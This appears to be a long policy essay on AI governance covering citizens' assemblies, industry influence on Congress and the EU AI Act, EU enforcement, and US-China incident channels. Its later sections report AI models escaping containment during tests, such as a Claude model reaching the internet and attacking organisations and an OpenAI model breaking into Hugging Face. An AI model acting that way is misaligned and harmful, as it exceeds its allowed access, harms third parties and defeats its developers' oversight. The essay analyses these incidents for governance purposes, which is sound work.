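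*From Clicks to Consensus* reports that panels usually reach a high level of agreement. But members can agree on a recommendation and still dislike the other party's supporters. In the best-known American test of deliberation and polarisation, held in 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports that participants moved closer together on policy and that their affective polarisation fell sharply compared with a control group. About a year later, the two groups still differed in how they voted, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement among those who had deliberated.

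*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether political conversations might have this effect because people soften when someone from the other party agrees with them or someone from their own party disagrees. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and briefly discussed it with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a Democrat or a Republican and to agree or disagree with the participant.

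Before the conversation, participants felt an average of 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points compared with an agreeable one from their own party, mainly by making them feel warmer towards their opponents. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly by making them feel cooler towards their own side. Neither changed participants' positions on the issue.

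When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, almost all the differences between the groups had disappeared. The exception was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their position.

The experiment is weak evidence about assemblies, because participants had at most four exchanges with a machine and no briefing or joint decision. Still, it gives a reason to expect AI to be a good subject for an assembly. Based on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer figures, a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican would agree about 55% of the time on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. If 90% of one party and 10% of the other thought so, the pair would agree only 18% of the time. An assembly on AI would therefore include many encounters between opposing partisans who agree, the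 kind that reduced hostility most in the experiment.

Even a lasting change would directly affect only the members. Snohomish County has more than 800,000 residents, and nearly all of them would have to hear about the assembly from someone else.

### Who gets heard otherwise

Congress usually learns about AI from invited witnesses. Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight, held in 2023 and 2024, in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She writes that ten of the sixteen participants represented industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. It places eight solely in the technology industry, lists three with both a current industry role and another role, and describes two as former industry staff. Together, these 13 witnesses were a majority. The rest were mostly academics and news media representatives, and nobody testified for a trade union or a consumer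 group.

Leach finds three recurring ideas in the hearings: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies have to lead it. She argues that senators adopted these ideas from the industry. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", though some witnesses had publicly called for one.

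The quotations are stronger evidence that senators and executives shared these ideas than of who influenced whom. For example, Leach pairs Senator Cory Booker's remark that nobody can put the AI genie back in the bottle with a similar one by Nvidia's chief scientist. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the scientist at the third, so Booker can't have got the phrase from the scientist's testimony.

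Anyone can send a written comment to a federal agency, but ordinary people's comments carry little of what officials look for. Tran and colleagues studied AI consultations in which agencies received 13,698 comments. They excluded most of the comments as too short to contain much substance. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the excluded comments, which made up 61% of all comments received. Among the longer comments, individuals cited 38% fewer sources than businesses at the same length, and businesses cited fewer than universities and civil society groups. In an earlier survey that Tran and colleagues cite, former environmental regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

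This channel therefore favours organisations with research staff, including many that criticise the industry. An assembly gives people without such staff some of the same advantages, because they can question experts and have time to turn a worry about biased software into a proposed limit on its error rate.

### Legitimacy without control

The main objection to company consultations is that they let a company claim public support without giving up any power. The company chooses the question, interprets the answers and can ignore them. Meta asked people how to handle harassment in virtual reality and Anthropic asked what principles a model should follow, but neither asked whether it should build its next product more slowly.

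Public authorities can also steer a panel. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls dependence on sponsors the main weakness of citizens' assemblies, because sponsors select the experts and set the priorities. In Snohomish, one member complained that facilitators dismissed concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations in their spare time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to append them to the report. The county also kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members could not question the people whose work they were making rules for. But residents can vote out the county council if they dislike what it does with the report, a power Claude's users do not have over Anthropic's board.

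Defenders of the company exercises reply that the exercises develop methods other people can use, which is partly true. Outsiders rarely have the means to turn public principles into a working frontier model, and Meta's forums showed that thousands of people in different countries can deliberate online. But the assembly in Snohomish relied mainly on small groups and sticky notes, and Ireland and France had held national assemblies before any of these exercises. Companies also don't have to use the methods they develop. Anthropic tested one in 2023 and still wrote its 2026 constitution mostly in-house.

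Landemore's own proposal runs into the same objection. She wants AI companies to start a global consultation through their chatbots, because no government can reach as many people so quickly, and to let slower human assemblies revise the results. She acknowledges that the models have values of their own and that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. The companies would also control the interviewer and the summary. A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), which she wrote with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, called for an assembly independent of both the labs and national governments.

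She and Tang describe the AI race as a stag hunt, like the slowdown game, and argue that labs need a witness they all trust. They think evaluators brought in by a lab cannot reassure its rivals when the lab also sets the risk thresholds. An independent assembly could set more credible thresholds, but it would still need expert evaluators with access to every lab, because ordinary citizens could not tell whether a lab was secretly training a stronger model.

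### What would make deliberation binding

An assembly needs a mandate from an authority with the power to act on its advice. The mandate should specify the decision at stake and allow members to change the question if they find it too narrow. It should also set a deadline for the assembly and require the authority to answer each recommendation, with reasons, by a second deadline.

In 2016, Ireland's parliament asked a citizens' assembly to consider the constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects, and said the government would respond to each recommendation and give a timetable for any referendum it accepted. The assembly recommended change, and 66% of voters approved it in 2018. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate relied more on President Emmanuel Macron's promise to pass on its proposals "without filter". He later rejected some of them, and the government weakened others.

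Snohomish falls between the two. Before the assembly met, HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* said the council was expected to explain which proposals it would adopt or reject and why. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council formally recognised the assembly's work in July 2026. This recognition does not put any of the 35 recommendations into effect.

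Authorities can also meet a duty to respond without changing their decisions. American agencies have to consider public comments before they issue a final rule, but a study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Its author argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. An assembly would have more power if its recommendations took effect unless the authority rejected them by a deadline.

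Congress could try this with the SAFE AI Act. The act might require the regulator to convene an assembly before setting a limit on the growth of AI capabilities, and to adopt the assembly's limit unless the regulator published reasons for a different one within 60 days. Courts might not let citizens who hold no federal office make the final decision, so the regulator would probably have to make it. This restriction would not apply to companies. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed that a citizens' assembly join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board, according to Democracy Without Borders. Company directors could block a product launch, which no participant in the earlier consultations could do.

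Deliberation also takes time, so Amodei's argument that pacing would allow for it matters. The Snohomish assembly took nearly ten weeks from its first meeting to presenting its report, not counting recruitment, and it covered only one county's use of AI. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening an assembly before an emergency to set the limits within which officials may act. For example, the assembly could decide what evidence would justify halting a training run and how long the halt could last without a vote in Congress.

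## The EU AI Act under industry and American pressure

The European Union gave a regulator power over frontier models in 2024 through its AI Act, while Congress is still deciding whether to do so. The Act applies in 27 countries and covers American companies that sell AI there. The European Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Companies, European governments and the US government have since tried to soften or delay the law, and the EU has agreed to some of these changes.

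EU laws begin as proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can both amend a proposal and must agree on one text before it becomes law.

### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act mainly regulates how people use AI. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets safety requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. Developers of these models must document how they work, inform the companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

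Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. These developers must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks it poses to the EU as a whole. They must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

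These duties don't limit how fast a company may improve its models. But the Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, a power that the three American state laws don't provide.

### The last weeks of negotiation

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI argued in a 2022 paper for EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Parliament disagreed after ChatGPT became popular, and its June 2023 text would have required every developer of a "foundation model" to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

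The most effective resistance came from European governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace binding rules on foundation models with "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, which would at first carry no penalties. France wanted to protect Mistral and Germany wanted to protect Aleph Alpha, two start-ups that hoped to compete with the American labs. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it.

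The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules for every general-purpose model but required only the developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks. Few models were large enough to fall into that category at the time, and most of them were American. France, Germany and Italy therefore won relief mainly for their own start-ups, while OpenAI and Google still faced the strictest duties. Less than three months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would make Europe less dependent on American companies.

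### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of model developers in general terms and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code or in some other way. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants. They published it on 10 July 2025, two months late and three weeks before the duties began.

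The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks. The final code requires signatories always to assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research are no longer on the compulsory list, and the code now treats automated research as a capability that could contribute to the other risks. Demoting automated research was unfortunate, because the speed limit Amodei proposed a year later is meant to restrain it.

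In February 2025 policy executives at Google and Meta publicly criticised drafts of the code, and in April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose it. Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had much less access. This access could plausibly have given developers influence, but it doesn't show that the drafters removed any particular risk from the list because a company asked. They may also have kept the risks that researchers knew best how to test for. The final code still requires outside evaluation of many models, with exceptions.

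OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and rejected those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal harmed the EU less than a lab's refusal to join a voluntary slowdown would harm the other labs.

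### The Digital Omnibus

Pressure then shifted from models to high-risk systems. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the AI rules. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In November the German and French leaders backed a one-year delay for high-risk systems.

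The US government opposed European digital rules more broadly. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay after all, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The Council and Parliament reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Köver's *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026) describes it as a loosening of industry's duties. The two institutions had hoped to finish in April but disagreed about products already covered by EU safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The table compares the original Act, the proposal and the final law, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending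 the AI Act* (2026) summarises.

| Rule | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | Once standards were ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | From 2 August 2027 | Once standards were ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarks, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
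| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it |
| AI in machinery | Full high-risk rules | No change | Separate rules, still to be written |
| AI "nudification" of real people | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned |

European companies had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for products. German machine makers had wanted their products taken out of the high-risk rules, and largely succeeded. Legislators also added a ban on nudification while Washington was demanding fewer rules. Pisonero Hernández recounts in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the ban followed a scandal over an American product, the Grok chatbot from Musk's company.

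The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began. According to White & Case, the Omnibus also widened the AI Office's powers to cover certain products that developers build on their own models.

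### Whether the Act needed repair

Supporters of the Omnibus say it corrected real defects, and they have a good case on the timetable. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the timetable problem to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. A company selling recruitment software in August 2026 would have had to prove that it met the requirements before standards bodies had finished defining a convenient way to do so. A large company could have paid lawyers to make a cautious guess, but a small one might have left the market.

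Some definitions were also too broad. Software that only makes a machine run more efficiently could have counted as a safety component, with the resulting paperwork, just because of the product it was in. Under the new text, the test is whether the software is meant to prevent harm or could endanger people if it failed. White & Case thinks the delay "does not materially reduce the work required", which suggests that most of the protections will eventually take effect.

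Late standards are a weaker excuse for changing the staff training requirement, which did not depend on them. Industry may also have been partly responsible for the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that over half the members of the European committee writing the AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Under the Commission's proposal, such a committee could have postponed the rules by working slowly, at least until the final deadline.

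Fergurson and Sochacka (2026) report in *Plenary round-up* that Parliament wanted fixed dates instead. Fixed dates remove the incentive to delay the standards, because the rules will start whether or not the standards are ready. But legislators chose the latest dates the Commission had suggested, so the rules can't start early either. The EU has also moved the deadline once already, which will make it harder to convince companies that it won't do so again in 2027.

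### Corporate power or worry about growth

Technology companies spend heavily on lobbying in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the industry's declarations in the EU's transparency register and found that declared annual spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Meta declared the most, at €10 million. Companies estimate these amounts themselves, and the totals cover all digital policy, not just the AI Act.

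The other explanation is that European politicians retreated because they feared economic decline. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in an influential 2024 report that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of complicated rules. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the Act's next stage, which covers high-risk systems. Governments that share his worry would want to help European companies adopt AI even without lobbying.

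Worry about growth seems to explain the cuts in the Omnibus better than control by the American frontier labs does. If the labs had been in control, the Omnibus would probably have weakened the rules on general-purpose models, which affect them most. Instead, it left those rules alone and mainly helped businesses that build AI into products or use it to make decisions about people. Many of these businesses are European, as were the governments and chief executives who asked most openly for a delay, although American software companies benefit too.

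The companies' influence is easier to see in the Code of Practice, where they had special access to the drafters and a compulsory list became shorter. They may also have influenced the Omnibus indirectly. Lobbyists have spent years telling officials that Europe has no Google because of regulation, and an official who believes this will seem to be acting on her own judgement. That would be an example of agenda-setting, which Wei and colleagues' interviewees ranked first.

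Europe's dependence on American technology fits partly under both explanations. American companies provide about 70% of Europe's cloud computing, and most of the leading models are American. European governments therefore have reason to be careful with these companies even when the companies ask for nothing, as Reis argued of states in general. The US government can also add threats. Parliament approved the Omnibus and the EU's side of a tariff deal with Washington in the same week, Fergurson and Sochacka report. The timing doesn't prove that one was traded for the other. The tariff law lets the Commission suspend the deal if the United States breaks its commitments, so Europe kept some leverage.

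### How united the European Parliament is

The European Parliament has eight political groups, none close to a majority. The table shows how the main ones voted on the original Act in March 2024 and on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, as percentages of the members who took part. The 2026 figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

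| Group | For the Act, 2024 | For the Omnibus, 2026 | Abstained, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 97% | 99% | 1% |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 99% | 88% | 9% |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 90% | 84% | 16% |
| Greens | 91% | 76% | 20% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 64% | 17% | 83% |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 77%, as Identity and Democracy | 26% | 66% |
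| The Left | 14% | 20% | 5% |

Identity and Democracy, the Patriots' nearest predecessor, had a somewhat different membership. In 2024 it voted for the Act, as did the Greens. Such agreement would be remarkable in the US Congress. The Left was the only group that mostly opposed the law.

By 2026 agreement in Parliament had weakened. In March, Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Omnibus by 569 votes to 45, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). In June the final compromise got only 423 votes, with 57 against and 174 abstentions. Left and right disagreed over how much to regulate. Groups to the right of the European People's Party, which supplied more than three quarters of the abstentions, thought the simplification did not go far enough, Pisonero Hernández reports, whereas the Greens and the Left thought the EU had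 "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all.

Parliament divided more sharply over an international AI convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that everyone who voted in the four groups from the centre-right to the Greens supported the convention. Among the Patriots, 89% voted against it.

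Nationality also affected how members voted. In 2024, 65 of the 73 French members who voted supported the Act. Of the 73 who voted in 2026, only seven supported the Omnibus and 57 abstained. Szczepanski (2026) notes in *AI Omnibus* that most French liberals and Socialists broke with their groups.

The EU is therefore less polarised than the United States over AI, but mainly in the sense that its divisions don't stop it from passing laws. The three groups in the centre supplied 338 votes for the Omnibus, more than half of the members who took part, so they could have passed it without any other support. In the Council, 55% of the member states can usually pass a law if they represent 65% of the population, so no single government has a veto like the American president's.

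This coalition is not guaranteed. The European People's Party and the three groups to its right hold 377 of the 718 seats, enough on paper to pass laws without the centre-left. They did so in November 2025 on another simplification law, which Euronews (2025) saw as a sign that the People's Party can choose its partners for each law. The Socialists therefore had to negotiate over the AI Act knowing that the People's Party could instead make a deal with the right that they would like even less.

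### Enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine, three per cent of annual turnover, is about eleven days' revenue. Because the Act uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum is a smaller share of current revenue for a company that is growing quickly. If revenue triples in a year, it is less than four days' revenue at the new level. An order to withdraw a model would hurt the company more, but the Commission might hesitate to issue one because European businesses that rely on the model would also lose it.

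In July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Two days before the new powers began, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

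Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the office had sent its first requests to the developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

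The Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, or in January 2027. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this plan to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Officially, the Commission was still studying the companies' replies. It had also asked whether the attacks hit any EU-based organisations.

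The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. The Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers told the press in October that the Commission therefore has no authority over them. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and neither company planned an attack.

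However, there are good arguments that the Act may cover models that companies use only internally. Andrš (2026) makes this case in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, citing OpenAI's finding that such a model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Under the Act's preamble, some models used for purely internal processes are exempt, but only if they do not affect people's rights, and models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The people who spoke to Bloomberg also thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

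Under a broad reading of the exemption, a lab could keep its most dangerous model in-house and use it to build the next one, with no obligations to the AI Office until it sold something. But a very narrow reading would make the exemption almost meaningless for developers of large models, and could discourage them from running the hard tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. The Commission could avoid both results by penalising developers for containing a test poorly rather than for running it.

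The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which it did, but might not require companies to report future incidents. European law probably still reached further in this case than California's.

An investigation would also test the Commission's willingness to withstand American pressure. When it fined Google €2.95 billion in a 2025 competition case, Trump threatened trade retaliation. Requests for information carry less of that risk because they require no fine or finding of guilt, and they let the Commission compare how rival labs contain and test their models. The labs in the slowdown game need some of this information about one another, but the Commission must keep their trade secrets confidential and has no mandate to coordinate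 a slowdown.

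## The United States, China and the argument that only a crisis brings agreement

The EU can fine an American lab or keep its models off the European market, but it can't make the United States and China agree on limits for their own developers. In a March 2026 paper for the London think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only after an AI disaster. Events later that year partly tested this claim.

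### From national advantage to deadlock

The argument starts with national advantage, because the United States and China both think advanced AI could give one of them a lead the other cannot close. Most of the leading companies are American, so Washington has little reason to accept a treaty when it can regulate them under its own laws. Chatham House maintains that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Smaller powers mostly want access to the technology, and they avoid rules that might cost them investment.

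Private firms hold most of the money, expertise and information that regulators would need. The paper cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. International bodies can't make up for this because they have few enforcement powers, and UN negotiations by consensus tend to produce agreements only as strong as the most reluctant country will accept. Governments also increasingly disagree about basic facts, which would make it hard to establish that someone had broken a rule.

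Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that binding coordination on frontier AI is nearly impossible for now. A severe shock could change this by making inaction worse than agreement and by weakening the people who normally block change. They don't think crises are desirable or reliably produce good rules.

The claim about private firms has held up least well. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the labs, and the Pentagon dispute showed how much pressure a government can put on one company. But a government that can control its own companies may still not want to, so this power doesn't end the deadlock between the United States and China.

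These premises explain why the two governments don't agree now, but not why a disaster would help. The slowdown game can show how it might. Suppose a government gets 4 for racing while the other slows, 3 if both slow, 2 if both race and 1 for slowing alone. Racing is better whatever the other does. Then a disaster convinces both governments that they will each lose 1.5 if either or both of them race. Racing alone is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 each gets if both slow. But racing together is worth 0.5 and slowing alone −0.5, so each still races if it expects the other to. A crisis can make both governments want an agreement without making them trust each other. In this example, each would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would slow before it was better off slowing too, just like the labs in the original game.

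The legal scholar Simon Chesterman made an earlier version of the argument in Just Security in 2023. He blamed the shift of power to companies, states' fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and the weakness of global institutions. Chesterman had proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he thought the comparison was flawed because states negotiated the nuclear agency while the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was fresh, and AI had caused no comparable shock.

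The nuclear example is even less encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not begin work until 1957, when both countries already had hydrogen bombs.

### Three past crises and what to prepare

The paper's strongest example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, and officials understood how the trouble was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and staff to respond. Governments then made the G20 their main economic forum, created the Financial Stability Board out of a weaker body, and agreed the Basel III standards on how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

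In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. An independent researcher stopped it that evening. Britain improved its handling of cyber emergencies afterwards, but the attack led to little international governance because no institution had a plan or the authority to respond.

COVID-19 was far more destructive, with over 7 million officially recorded deaths and an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths. Yet disputes over its origin, distrust of experts and competition for vaccines kept governments from acting together, and the World Health Organization couldn't compel them to.

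Wilkinson and colleagues infer that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when nobody can deny the problem, it harms all the major powers about equally, people trust the experts in the field, and suitable institutions already exist. They base this on three cases chosen for their variety, which can't establish it. Even the financial crisis is weaker evidence than the argument needs, because the Basel III rules that followed it are not a treaty and take effect only where national authorities adopt them.

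The 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which the paper discusses only briefly, is a better example. Five months after the accident, states adopted a convention that requires them to warn one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

Governments have little time to negotiate during an emergency, so most of the paper's advice concerns preparation. It recommends that they draft agreements in advance, in separate parts that they can combine to suit the crisis. A draft on reducing hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, existed for years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The paper also recommends that governments decide beforehand which AI risks are unacceptable, give AI safety institutes formal emergency roles, and create emergency powers with defined triggers and judicial limits. It calls for ways to shut models down quickly and direct lines of communication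 between rival governments, and would require companies to share more of what they know.

This advice assumes some of the cooperation that the paper describes as nearly impossible, because even a first draft would require states to agree on their main obligations. The paper's answer is that governments can agree on a text without committing to it, and leave enforcement and sovereignty until later. That would save time in an emergency, but those two issues are the most likely to divide the United States and China.

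### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, gave politicians a real example of AI models escaping from a test and acting outside their developer's control.

Companies, legislators and governments did a great deal over the next five months. The table separates the break-in's plausible influence on their actions from causes that already existed.

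| What followed | Link to the break-in | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Staff statement on pacing, July | Came soon after OpenAI's disclosure | Fear that AI would begin to improve itself |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown, September | He gave the break-in as a reason | AI was speeding up AI research |
| White House accord, September | Signatories promised to stop models hacking other systems | Labs already had internal safety checks |
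| EU requests for information, autumn | Followed the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents | The 2024 AI Act had set the date when enforcement would begin |
| SAFE AI Act, November and December | Would make developers liable for models' unintended actions | Congress had debated federal AI rules since 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, July and November | No clear link; Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos | A first draft existed in June |
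| Illinois audit law, July | None; legislators had already passed it | California and New York had similar laws |

The break-in seems to have influenced what people asked for more than whether they acted. It most clearly affected Amodei's essay and the accord's promises about hacking. It was not the only cause of either, since Anthropic disclosed attacks by one of its own models the same month.

The break-in met two of the paper's four conditions. Nobody could deny the problem, because OpenAI had disclosed it, and cybersecurity has experts whom governments already consult. But the known damage fell on one company in New York, so China suffered no comparable loss, and no international body was responsible for responding. The result fits the paper's argument, since the break-in contributed to voluntary promises and national bills but not to a binding agreement between states.

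The argument that only a crisis brings agreement is difficult to disprove. If a shock doesn't lead to a treaty, its supporters can say the shock wasn't severe enough. A fair test would have to specify beforehand how severe a crisis must be and what agreement should follow.

### The US-China incident channel

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups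 could help keep disputes from escalating.

The break-in may have made the channel seem more urgent, but American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and both governments' announcements in 2026 referred to the "next" exchange.

The two announcements differ slightly in their terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the White House describing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and China's State Council referring to AI in both places. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI. The difference would matter if American officials reserved "super intelligence" for the most advanced models, because China might then count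 an accident with a less advanced model as an incident when the United States did not.

By 17 November the governments had also not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The convention that followed Chernobyl covers most of these points for nuclear accidents. It defines a reportable accident by its possible effect on another country, lists the information a state must provide, and requires each state to name a contact point.

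A warning also has to be believable. Suppose that of every 100 intrusions by American AI models into Chinese systems, 90 are accidents and 10 are deliberate attacks. If Washington reports every accident and passes off half the attacks as accidents, Beijing receives 95 warnings, of which about 5% are lies. If Washington reports only 30 of the accidents and passes off all ten attacks as accidents, a quarter of the 40 warnings are lies. A warning would then raise the apparent chance of an attack from 10% to 25%. Prompt warnings are more credible, because an attacker has little reason to reveal an intrusion that nobody has noticed.

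Washington can report only the accidents it knows about. No federal law on frontier AI requires labs to disclose them, and California's definition of a serious incident might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If a model did this to a Chinese ministry, Washington could warn Beijing only if the model's developer noticed the intrusion and disclosed it. The channel therefore needs good reporting rules inside each country.

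The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found show how hard it is to define an incident. They could threaten systems in many countries, even though no model had escaped or attacked anyone. A detailed warning might help China protect its banks, but it could also show Chinese intelligence how to attack American ones.

### What each government wants

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary of the agreement lists neither subject. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow even that.

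Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. There Trump opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, while Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

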